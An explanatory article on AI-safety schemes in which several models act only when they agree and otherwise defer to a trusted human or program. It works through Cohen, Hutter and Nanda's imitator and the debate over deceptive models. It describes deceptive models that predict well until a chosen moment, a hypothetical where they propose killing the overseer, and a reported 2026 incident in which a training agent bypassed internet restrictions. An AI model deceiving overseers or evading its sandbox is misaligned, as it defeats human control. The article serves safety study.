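# Model sets and ensembles with fallback to a trusted policy in safe AI training

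## What a model set with a fallback is for, and how it works in outline

In a model set with a fallback, several machine-learning models propose what to do next, and a trusted way of acting, called the *reference policy*, takes over when their proposals differ too much. The reference policy is often a person, such as a doctor who oversees a surgical robot or a driver who can take the wheel of an autonomous car. It can also be an older program whose behaviour its owners already accept. The idea has roots in programs that ask a supervisor for help when they are uncertain. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites examples of such programs from as early as 1997. Some versions of a model set with a fallback are mathematical ideals that no computer could run in full, while others train a handful of ordinary neural networks and compare their outputs.

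### Many models fit the same data

Training selects a model for its performance on a collection of examples. Many settings of a large network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) perform about equally well on those examples but give different outputs on a new kind of input, much as many curves can pass through the same ten points on a graph and differ at the eleventh. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, as in D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A good record on the training data, or on similar test data, cannot show which of the candidates will behave well later. Nor can it rule out a deceptive model, one that predicts correctly until a chosen moment and then errs to serve its own aim.

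The candidate that training produces depends partly on chance, because an arbitrary number, the random seed, sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. To study this effect, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new language models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Earlier work had found that such slight differences can lead to significantly different results, and the new study had enough runs to identify individual outliers.

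Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the word-by-word predictions of such models differ, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. After a uniform start, the models converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly began to converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words (such as "the" and "of") than on rare words and content words. The study did not measure safety, but the pattern is roughly what a model set needs. The models tend to agree where examples are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce, so their disagreement can serve as a warning that a single model's one answer does not provide.

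### Errors that nobody can undo

Mistakes on new inputs would matter less if the system could always try again, and most learning theory assumes that it can. In *online learning*, a learner acts and learns at the same time and is scored on all its actions, including early mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) observes that most algorithms for this setting in effect try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. That approach suits a learner whose actions have no lasting effects, or one that is returned to its starting position after each attempt (a *reset*), but not a surgical robot, which can injure a patient permanently.

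A learner with a low average error rate can still be likely to cause irreparable harm over many steps. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of such harm, the chance of getting through a thousand steps without it is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore score a learner by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, whereas the standard theory adds up payoffs.

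No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome without resets if the learner has only its own experience to go on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The learner can't safely try an action or rule it out. Some earlier theory avoids this problem by grading a learner only on what it does from its current position onwards, but a learner already in Hell then gets a perfect grade, because its remaining actions are all equally bad. The other options are to tell the learner about the dangers in advance, which requires designers to know them, or to let it ask someone who does.

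Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, accept that for some tasks all the dangerous learning can be done in a simulation, where a crash does no harm. This would not work for their example of a sales representative at a software company who deals with potential clients by email. A relationship with a real client cannot be restarted, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients will want.

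A model can also reach the outside world during training. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had got around the company's internet restrictions during a training run. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent was working on a search task on 20 September and should have had only an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones, but paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI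 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI added that the reward signal in the run already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the penalty could only come after the questions had gone out. A learner that discovers a prohibition by losing reward has already broken it, whether or not its developers call that phase training. The incident gives no evidence on whether a set of models would have disagreed at the crucial step.

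### Policies, weights and realizability

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given everything that has happened so far. In *imitation learning*, the learner tries to act as a demonstrator would, and the demonstrator is the reference policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries to maximize its total numerical reward, so it may outperform its reference policy, which is called the mentor in this setting.

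An imitator's set contains competing models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. A reward-seeking learner may instead keep competing models of how the world responds to its own actions, as Cohen and Hutter's does.

A Bayesian learner attaches a number to every model. The *prior weight* is the probability it gives the model before any data arrive. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda mention one way to set it: treat each model as a computer program and halve the weight for every extra bit of length, so that short programs start ahead. The *posterior weight* is the probability after the data. For an imitator it follows the rule

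w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ)

where π is a model of the demonstrator, h is the history so far, w(π) is the prior weight, and the product runs over the steps k at which the demonstrator acted. Each factor is the probability that the model gave, in the situation hₖ, to the action aₖ that the demonstrator actually took. The learner then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Steps at which the learner acted alone contribute nothing, since they reveal nothing about what the demonstrator would have done.

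*Realizability* is the assumption that the true demonstrator, or the true environment, is one of the models in the set. Bayesian updating only shifts weight among those models, so if the truth is missing, the weight ends up on the model nearest to it, which may still be wrong on a rare input that matters. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume realizability throughout, but concede that it is infeasible in many contexts because a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly.

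When the models disagree, the system can either defer or abstain. *Deferral* hands the decision to the reference policy, and each handover is called a *query*. *Abstention* returns no output, and no other policy takes over. Abstaining can do little harm when a chatbot leaves a question unanswered, but a car at motorway speed keeps moving without a steering command, probably with bad results.

### The common loop

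Most of the schemes share one procedure, which the essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls the "consensus algorithm". The steps below include the ranking step that Bayesian versions add.

1. Keep a collection of models that have each done well on the data so far.
2. Rank them by posterior weight and retain the leaders, the *top set*. An *ensemble*, a set of separately trained neural networks, can skip the ranking and count all members equally.
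3. Put the present situation to every retained model and compare the proposals.
4. If the proposals agree closely enough, act on them. If they do not, defer or abstain.
5. After a query, use the reference policy's choice to reweight, retrain or discard models, and go back to the start.

The safety argument rests on two assumptions, that at least one model in the top set is always right and that the system acts only on unanimous proposals. A bad model then cannot steer the outcome on its own, because it can only agree with the good model or break the consensus and force a query.

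This example returns to the sales representative, with invented numbers. An assistant has learned to answer her email, and a client asks for a discount. The assistant can refuse it, grant it or forward the message to a manager. Three models of the representative remain in the set. Models A and B predict that she will refuse, and model C predicts that she will grant the discount. The small remaining probability in each row of the table is for forwarding the message.

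| Model | Weight before | Probability of "refuse" | Probability of "grant" | Weight after she refuses | Weight after she grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 5% | 63% | 11% |
| B | 30% | 85% | 5% | 36% | 7% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 90% | 1% | 82% |

A majority vote of the three models would refuse. A learner that averages the models by weight and picks the most likely action would also refuse, since the average gives refusal a probability of 71.5 per cent. A rule that requires unanimity would send the email to the representative, because C disagrees with the other two models.

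Suppose the representative grants the discount because she knows that this client is about to renew a large contract. Model C gave that choice a probability of 90 per cent and the other two models gave it 5 per cent each, so multiplying the old weights by these probabilities and rescaling raises C's weight from 20 per cent to 82 per cent. Under the majority rule, the assistant would have wrongly refused the discount without asking her, and the weights would not have changed, because only a query provides new evidence about her decisions. If she refuses instead, C's weight drops to about 1 per cent, and a scheme that discards models with so little weight will handle the next such email without her.

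### Where the schemes differ

The example took for granted several choices that designers have to make, including which models to include in the set. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* mentions taking a Bayesian learner's top hundred hypotheses, or every hypothesis with a weight above 0.01 per cent, or, for neural networks, training a hundred times with different starting parameters and settings. Cohen and Hutter add models in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share of the total. With a share of 75 per cent, the set in the example would contain only A and B, and the assistant would refuse the discount without asking anybody. With 95 per cent, it would also contain C, and the assistant would email the representative. A bigger set is more likely to contain a model that is right about the unusual case, but also more likely to contain one that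 disagrees for no good reason.

Agreement needs a definition too. It could require only that the models share the same most likely action, or that their probabilities fall within a narrow band. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator sets the probability of taking each action to the lowest that any top-ranked model assigns it, and queries with the remaining probability. A reward-seeking learner compares predicted consequences instead, so Cohen and Hutter judge a plan by the lowest return that any top-ranked model predicts for it, which they call pessimism.

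The fallback may be a human demonstrator or a program with a known safe record. If there is neither, the system abstains. No scheme can make a careless reference policy careful. Both papers by Plaut and his co-authors allow the mentor to be suboptimal and measure the learner against that mentor, so their guarantees are for performance close to the mentor's, whether good or bad.

### What it costs

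Queries take up the time of the person or program that answers them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on a toy task with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 random seeds, it made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, or about 1.5 per cent. However, the task was set in a small artificial world, and the true demonstrator was sure to be among the candidates. In general, the number of queries can be far higher. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that, without further conditions on the mentor, an algorithm must either keep querying or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Queries can also come at a bad time, as in the example in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* of a self-driving car that asks for feedback just when it needs to swerve.

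When a system abstains, the user gets no answer. Abstaining takes none of a supervisor's time, but the system also learns nothing from it, because it isn't given the action a reference policy would have taken. A system can avoid every error by refusing everything, so a low error rate means little unless the refusal rate is reported with it.

Computation grows with the size of the set, so running a hundred networks takes about a hundred times as much as running one. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* bases the size of the set on the odds that a training run yields a safe system. If one run in ten does, a set of around ten should give a high chance of safety, and if only one in ten thousand does, the set needs around ten thousand. These sizes are optimistic, since ten independent runs at one in ten give about a 65 per cent chance that at least one is safe, and reaching 95 per cent takes 29.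 The runs are also unlikely to be independent, as the essay stresses, because whatever makes one run of a training method unsafe probably affects the others too. Exact Bayesian versions need even more computation, and Cohen and Hutter describe intractability as the trade-off for their guarantee.

Lost performance is harder to measure. A system that takes only the actions every leading model rates well will miss good actions that one of them rates poorly, and a pessimistic learner avoids novelty, even when it would have led to better results. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent relies on its mentor to explore, and they prove that the value of its policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's.

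## Imitating a demonstrator by the lowest probability among top-ranked models

The imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's 2022 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* is a Bayesian version of the common loop. It starts with only a prior about the demonstrator, acts in a world that never resets, and has no separate training phase. At first the demonstrator makes most decisions, and the imitator gradually takes over as its leading models come to agree. Five theorems bound how much help it needs and how far events can depart from what would have happened with the demonstrator in charge.

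Earlier theory dealt with short episodes that the learner could repeat. An imitator that makes one mistake may reach a situation the demonstrator would never have been in, where the demonstrator's examples are of little use, so one error leads to more. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a result by Ross and Bagnell (2010) for an imitator that errs at a rate ε in the demonstrator's own situations. Over an episode of T steps, its error in the situations it creates for itself can reach T²ε. If ε is one in ten thousand and T is 100, that limit is 1. Later methods slow this growth, and one by Judah and colleagues (2014) also reduces the number of demonstrations by choosing when to ask for them. But all of them rely on resets, which let the learner start again even after a serious mistake.

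### The algorithm

The imitator first updates its posterior weights by the rule given earlier, which counts only the demonstrator's own choices. It then ranks the models by posterior weight and forms the top set. The model in nth place gets in if

w(πₙ | h) ≥ α × [w(π₁ | h) + … + w(πₙ | h)]

where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose in advance. In other words, a model needs at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α lets more models in. The set can never hold more than 1/α models, because the nth model weighs no more than any of those above it and so has at most one nth of the combined weight.

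Next, the imitator looks up the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to each action, and takes the action with that probability. Different models usually supply the minimum for different actions, so these probabilities tend to add up to less than one. The imitator queries with the remainder:

θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | h)

where the minimum runs over the top set and the sum over all actions. When it queries, the demonstrator chooses the action for that step, and her choice goes into the next update.

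Adding a model to the top set can lower the minimum probability assigned to an action but never raise it, so a bad model can only make the imitator ask the demonstrator more often. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the work, presented this as a way to limit deceptive models, but other researchers disputed that claim.

The following example has four models, two actions and an α of 0.1.

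| Model | Posterior weight | Combined weight down to this row | Share of the combined weight | In the top set? | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 37.5% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 15.8% | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 5% | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Model 4 falls short of the required 10 per cent. Among the other three, the lowest probability for A is 0.6 and the lowest for B is 0.1, so the imitator takes A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.1, and queries with probability 0.3. A learner that averaged all four models by weight would take A with probability 0.785 and B with probability 0.215, and would never query.

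Suppose the same situation comes up again and the imitator queries the demonstrator. If she chooses A at this query and the next, model 3's weight falls to about 8 per cent and it drops out of the set. With models 1 and 2 left, the imitator takes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1, and its query probability falls to 0.1. If she chooses B at the first query, models 2 and 3 rise to 28 per cent each, model 1 falls to 23 per cent, and model 4 enters the set with 21 per cent. The lowest probability for each action is then 0.1, and the imitator queries with probability 0.8. A surprising answer makes the imitator more cautious, and a model outside the top set can return. The imitator cannot delete a model after one bad prediction, because the demonstrator may vary her behaviour at random.

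In the earlier example of the client who wants a discount, all three models would be in the top set at this α, and the assistant would email the representative 85 per cent of the time. It would refuse, grant or forward the request 5 per cent of the time each, because that is the lowest probability any of the models gives each choice. The rule is less strict than requiring the models to predict the same action, since the imitator may take any action that every top-ranked model gives the demonstrator some chance of taking.

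### Queries fade and the true model stays in the set

Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator's model, |A| the number of available actions, and θₜ the query probability at step t. Theorem 1 limits querying over the imitator's whole, endless lifetime:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where E is the expected value. Since the right-hand side is finite, the query probability has to shrink towards zero. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities, though, and leaves the total number of queries unlimited. If the query probability at step t were 1/t, the cubes would add up to about 1.2, while the expected number of queries would grow forever, if very slowly. The theorem does limit how often the imitator can be very unsure. Every step with a query probability above one half adds at least 1/8 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most eight times the right-hand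 side.

A low query rate would be dangerous if the imitator had discarded the correct model. Theorem 2 shows that the true model stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. As long as the demonstrator behaves as that model predicts, the inverse weight is not expected to rise after her next answer. A gambler's money in a fair casino behaves the same way, and a gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever holding £100. Similarly, the inverse weight starts at 1/w and has at most an α/w chance of ever reaching 1/α, which it must do before the true model can leave the set.

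In the example above, α is much too large. If the weights in the table are the prior and model 2 is the true model, the theorem allows a one in three chance that it drops out at some point. If model 4 is true, it is missing from the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

Theorem 3 compares the imitator's action probabilities with the demonstrator's. While the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability that any top model gives an action cannot exceed the action's true probability, and the gaps over all actions add up to θ. For example, if model 2 is the true one, the gaps are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so θ is 0.3. The cubed gaps therefore obey the limit in Theorem 1, divided by 1 − α/w to account for the chance that the true model drops out. An imitator that queried at every step would match the demonstrator perfectly but save her no work,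 so the theorems are useful only in combination. Together, they show that with high probability the imitator comes to act like the demonstrator while querying her less and less.

### Why the leading models converge

The proof of Theorem 1 starts with a simpler problem, in which a learner predicts a sequence and sees every outcome. At each step, the learner averages the predictions of the n highest-ranked models, weighted by their posteriors. This average cannot keep making large errors, because models that predict worse than the true model lose weight to it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the average's squared errors over all time is at most 6/w + 3 for any n, where w is the true model's starting weight.

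An average can be right even when its members are wrong in opposite directions, so the proof also compares the average of the top n models with the average of the top n − 1. Both end up close to the truth, and they differ only by the contribution of model n. If model n has a substantial share of the weight, it must also be close to the truth, because otherwise it would pull the larger average away. In the example, model 3 has 15.8 per cent of the weight of the top three, so if the averages of the top two and the top three are both within some distance of the truth, model 3 is within about twelve times that distance.

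The entry rule gives every member of the top set a share of at least α, so this multiple is at most 2/α. The α⁻³ in the theorem comes from squaring the errors, which gives a factor of α⁻², and from the set having up to 1/α members.

The cube of θ arises because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ. For a learner that sees every outcome, the proof bounds the sum of the squared disagreement among the leading models. The imitator's disagreement is also θ, so its square is θ², and multiplying by the probability of seeing the choice gives θ³.

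Relying on only the top-ranked models makes the theoretical error bounds much worse. The bound on total error is typically of order log(1/w) for a full Bayesian average over every model, but of order 1/w for the top-ranked models. With half a million equally weighted models, these are about 13 and 500,000. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call their route to the 1/w bound "fairly circuitous" and do not know whether its dependence on α can be improved.

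### From single actions to whole histories

One wrong action may be enough to cause a disaster, so Theorems 4 and 5 compare whole histories of actions and observations. They require an extra condition, which the paper calls fairness: the environment and the demonstrator may respond to earlier actions but not to who chose them.

Both theorems rest on one inequality. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes an action unaided with at most the demonstrator's own probability. It also queries with probability θ, and the demonstrator may then take that action herself. Adding the two gives

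P(a happens) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(the demonstrator would choose a)

If model 1 is the true one, action B happens with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, exactly 1.3 times the demonstrator's 0.1. These factors multiply over a history, and each approaches 1 as querying becomes rare. The factors often overstate the risk. For example, when θ is 1, the demonstrator makes every choice, so the true ratio is 1, but the inequality allows a ratio of 2.

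Theorem 4 turns this into a limit on the KL divergence between the histories that the imitator would produce and those that the demonstrator would produce. Provided the true model stays in the top set and α is less than w, the divergence over the first t steps is at most

|A|^(1/3) × α⁻¹ × (24/w + 12)^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

The total may grow, but at most in proportion to t^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero. KL divergence is not symmetrical, and this version would be infinite if the imitator could cause an event that was impossible under the demonstrator. Because the total is finite at every step, the imitator can't cause such events, though the demonstrator may cause some that the imitator never would.

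Theorem 5 is the main safety result. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1, and write x for t²s/27p. The probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge, and with the true model in the top set throughout, is at most

t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³

The limit shrinks towards zero as p does, but very slowly. Even when p is extremely small, squaring it (which roughly doubles the number of zeros after the decimal point) only divides the limit by about eight.

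Earlier theory assumed a maximum possible loss, which makes a rise in an event's probability from 1 to 2 per cent about as bad as a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider the rise from one in a billion much more worrying. People keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1 per cent, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda write that if a demonstrator would never do something, "there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that".

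A much stronger guarantee holds for events that the demonstrator would never cause. The inequality above bounds the probability of such an event by a multiple of the demonstrator's probability, which is zero, so the event cannot happen while the true model is in the set. Its overall probability is so at most α/w, the chance that the true model ever drops out.

### A travel agency with half a million models

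The toy task mentioned earlier is set in an invented travel agency. The demonstrator looks after three clients, and when one of them needs a restaurant, she sends four yes-or-no answers to a colleague who finds one. The answers specify whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and photogenic food. She chooses them partly at random because clients like variety. For each client and question, the probability of "yes" is fixed at one third, two thirds or 1. With three possible values for each of the twelve client-and-question pairs, there are 3¹² = 531,441 models of the demonstrator, one of which is exactly right.

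A client quits when there is strong evidence that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities, meaning that some other set of probabilities makes them more than 100 times as likely. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda set α to 10⁻¹⁴. The imitator averaged 487 queries per run, give or take 53, and lost no clients in any of the 20 runs. No request arrives in about five steps in eight. Every model then predicts with certainty that the demonstrator will do nothing, so the imitator does not query. It queried the demonstrator on about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 requests in each run. No losses in 20 runs is a good result, but at the 95 per cent confidence level it is compatible with a chance of up to 14 per cent of losing a client in any one run.

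At step 1,000 of one run, the tiny α let a model with very little weight lower the imitator's probability. For one combination of answers for the second client, the model with nearly all the weight gave a probability of 0.222. Another model had only about one four-millionth of that weight but was still in the top set. It gave the combination a probability of 0.111, so the imitator had to use 0.111. A larger α would have excluded that model and saved some queries, but all the reported runs used the same α.

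Some of the theoretical bounds for this task are much stronger than others. If all the models start with equal weight, w is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, and by Theorem 2 the chance of ever losing the true model is at most about five in a billion. The same bound applies to the chance that the imitator ever sends the Michelin-star client to a restaurant without a star, since the demonstrator never would.

By contrast, the limit in Theorem 1 is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ with 17 possible actions (the 16 combinations of answers, plus doing nothing). This limit applies to the sum of the cubed query probabilities, not to the number of queries, which was 487. A probability's cube never exceeds the probability itself, so the expected sum of cubes over these runs cannot exceed the expected number of queries. Even if the imitator queried at every step, the sum over a run of 32,768 steps would be 32,768, so the theorem places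 no practical restriction on queries until a run lasts longer than 10⁵⁰ steps.

Theorem 5 is just as loose here. Its limit falls below 1 in a run of this length only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the bad event is less than about 10 to the power of minus 27 quintillion. The experiment is therefore better evidence than Theorem 5 that the imitator rarely loses clients by getting proportions slightly wrong, but it covers only a world with three clients and a model set that contains the true model.

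### What the guarantees assume

All five theorems assume realizability. This is in one respect less restrictive than it seems, because the class may contain every computer program that describes a policy, and a model may depend on the whole history. In principle, the theorems can therefore cover a demonstrator who learns, gets tired or changes her habits, provided that some program in the class describes how her behavior changes.

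In practice the true model will often be missing from the class, and all the leading models can then make the same mistake. Suppose no model of the sales representative can recognise sarcasm, and an angry client writes, "Wonderful, why not double my order?" If every model predicts with 99 per cent confidence that the representative will double the order, the imitator will probably double it without asking her. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda conjecture that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation in its class rarely would, but they leave approximate realizability to later work.

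Some later work drops the realizability assumption, but it requires a learner that can be reset. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) explains that the assumption can fail even when a person demonstrates a task by remotely controlling the same model of robot as the learner's. The method starts the learner in states taken from the demonstrations and lets it practise from there, which earlier research had found to reduce the practice needed exponentially. A laboratory can reset a simulated robot to such states, but nobody can reset the sales representative's clients.

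Designers also must choose α without knowing w. If they set α too high, the true model may never be in the set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating w, because it depends entirely on the prior. Making α ten times smaller cuts the allowed chance of losing the true model by a factor of ten, but makes the limit in Theorem 1 a thousand times larger. For the travel agency, an α of 10⁻⁹ would have been about three orders of magnitude below w. The limit would then be about 2 × 10³⁵, still far too large to be useful, and the chance of losing the true model could be as high as one in 1,900. The same choice arises in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), which uses the imitator as the policy that a reward-seeking learner must stay close to.

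The limit in Theorem 1 grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w, because it contains the factors 24/w and α⁻³, and α has to be smaller than w. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit of program length, each extra bit in the demonstrator's description makes the limit 16 times larger. For a demonstrator whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits (125 bytes, about the length of a short sentence), the limit exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the fourth power a weakness of their approach and consider better rates a promising area for research.

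They also suggest, informally, that the problem could be reduced by having the demonstrator make every decision for the first N steps, then using the resulting posterior weights as the new prior. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true model's weight roughly doubles each time and grows about a million-fold after twenty steps. In the worst case, though, each step exposes only one of many wrong models, and the true model's weight barely grows. A deceptive model that behaves well until after step N would lose no weight relative to the true model during this phase.

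Fairness can also fail in ordinary ways. A client might treat a reply differently because it arrived within a second and so clearly came from a machine. A demonstrator who answers only a few difficult questions a week might get out of practice or rush her answers because she assumes that the system handles everything important. In such cases, Theorems 1 to 3 still hold if the class contains a model of how she behaves, but Theorems 4 and 5 do not. The formal setting also assumes that she answers within the same step, so it doesn't cover cases like a car that must swerve before its driver can react.

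The idealised learner has no efficient implementation. If every program in the class runs in linear time, a computer could in principle calculate the imitator's policy, but the number of programs it would have to search doubles with each extra bit of length. The travel agency avoids this exhaustive search because its half a million models break down into twelve independent features with three values each.

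### The limit on an imitator's ability

A perfect imitator performs only as well as its demonstrator and makes the same mistakes at the same rate. If another kind of training can produce systems that outperform every human, companies will have a strong incentive to use that instead, and the safety of imitators will then matter little. Imitators can still work faster than people and without breaks, and many copies could divide up a project like a company's staff. But if the copies make a thousand times as many decisions as the demonstrator did, her one-in-a-million mistakes will happen a thousand times as often.

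Imitation could also proceed in rounds. A person assisted by several imitators can do more than she can alone, so a new imitator could learn from her assisted work and become the assistant in the next round. But each round adds errors, so the guarantee weakens as the system becomes more capable.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that this limit makes imitators safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, and a highly advanced imitator is likely to imitate people well. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible.

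This does not answer the worry about competition, since Cohen and Hutter do not claim that imitators could match such planners. They do call for regulation that restricts the spread of dangerous planners without heavily burdening safer methods. If that regulation worked, imitators would not have to compete with the most capable planners, but without it companies would still have an incentive to abandon imitation.

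Cohen and Hutter also consider whether an imitator could exceed its demonstrator by accident. David Krueger (2019) argued that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler concept than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might adopt the first and plan far better than the people it learned from, with dangerous results. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to explain all the data, and one that describes people as behaving normally in most situations but optimally in a few would be oddly complicated. They add that optimal planning would include taking over the world to make sure the goal is achieved. No human has ever planned that way, and even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from such planning.

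The reply is most convincing for a Bayesian learner, which weighs complete explanations against the whole record. A neural network might develop a general ability to plan early in training and learn the human limits on that ability only later, so for a period it would plan better than the humans it learns from. The minimum rule would give some protection against this. As long as one model in the top set still predicts ordinary human behaviour, it will give a superhuman plan almost no probability, so the imitator will hardly ever carry out the plan unaided.

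## What happens if some models in the set are deceptive

An honest model in the top set can block a deceptive one only by forcing a query, and with enough deceptive models the queries might never stop. In 2021, several researchers commenting on Michael Cohen's Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* tried to work out how many queries there would be. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger were his main critics, while Vanessa Kosoy defended the general approach and proposed her own version.

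### Why a deceptive model can rank highly

Hubinger coined the term *inner alignment* for the problem in the post's title, which is that training may select a model whose aim differs from the one its developers intended. Bayesian updating does not penalise such a model while it predicts well. Suppose an honest model and a deceptive model have both assigned a probability of 90 per cent to every choice the demonstrator has made so far. Each update multiplies both weights by the same factor, so after a million steps their ratio is the same as it was in the prior.

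Koen Holtman, another commenter, used a deliberately extreme example to show how much depends on the top set. A demonstrator works alone beside a machine and keeps a hammer to smash it if it misbehaves. Every model in the machine's set, except the true model of the demonstrator, has a goal he would object to. These models predict him correctly until he is distracted, and then they all propose killing him. If the true model is in the top set, it gives that action zero probability, so the machine cannot take it on its own. The machine queries him, he chooses something else, and all the deceptive models lose their weight at once.

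Now suppose there are 10 billion models with equal weights and α is 10⁻⁴. The top set holds only 10,000 models, and the true model has a one in a million chance of being among them, so the machine will almost certainly kill the demonstrator. Later queries get no reply, so the surviving weight goes to models that predict he will do nothing. An α of 10⁻¹¹ would admit all 10 billion models and prevent the killing. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise setting α well below the true model's prior weight, but at 10⁻¹¹ any of the 10 billion models can force a query.

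An honest model that is only nearly right can also drop out of the top-ranked models. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski imagines several incomplete models of a woman called Sally. An honest model happens to be right about her feelings on flowers, and a deceptive one about her feelings on butter. If butter becomes important to Sally for a while, the honest model may drop out, leaving only deceptive models at the top. Cohen replied that each lucky guess should have both an honest and a deceptive version, so the relative weight of the two kinds is what matters. He granted that a learner that does not examine every model might miss the honest version.

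### Christiano's example

Christiano described a case in which the number of queries grows with the number of models. There are N models of the demonstrator, one true and the others deceptive, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At every decision, exactly one model disagrees with the rest. That model is usually a deceptive one making its only attempt. But at one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, the true model is the one that disagrees, and all the deceptive models recommend the same catastrophic action.

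The learner cannot tell this decision from the others, so it can never safely follow the majority. It has to query at each disagreement until it reaches the one where the true model disagrees with all the others, and that answer eliminates every remaining deceptive model. Each earlier answer eliminates only one deceptive model, because the rest predicted it correctly. With 1,000 models, each equally likely to be the true one, this takes about 500 queries on average and 999 at worst. Ten would be enough if every answer eliminated half the remaining models.

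If all N models have equal weight, the true model's prior weight is 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the inverse of that weight. Christiano thought a correct model of a person probably had a prior weight below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion, whose inverse has about 30 trillion digits.

Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrepresentative of most learning. If a learner's first observation were a paragraph of his comment, he wrote, at least half the models with more prior weight than the true one would have predicted something else. While each answer eliminates models at that rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the true model's prior weight. It grows faster once the only remaining rivals are models that could predict everything correctly but err on purpose. By then, the true model's weight relative to the deceptive models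 matters much more than its original weight. If the deceptive models together weigh a thousand times as much as the true one, and each errs at a different step, the learner may need about a thousand queries, rather than the ten suggested by the logarithm of a thousand.

### Kosoy's sketch

Kosoy proposed a procedure for a simplified learner. The demonstrator has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and each model predicts one of them with certainty, so one wrong prediction refutes it. The designers must know an upper limit ε (epsilon) on the total prior weight of the deceptive models, and a lower limit δ (delta) on the prior weight of the true model. The learner discards every model with a weight below δ. At each step it adds up the prior weights of the unrefuted models that predict 0, which gives p₀, and of those that predict 1, which gives p₁. It then follows three rules:

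- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or no remaining model predicts 1, output 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or no remaining model predicts 0, output 1.
- Otherwise, query.

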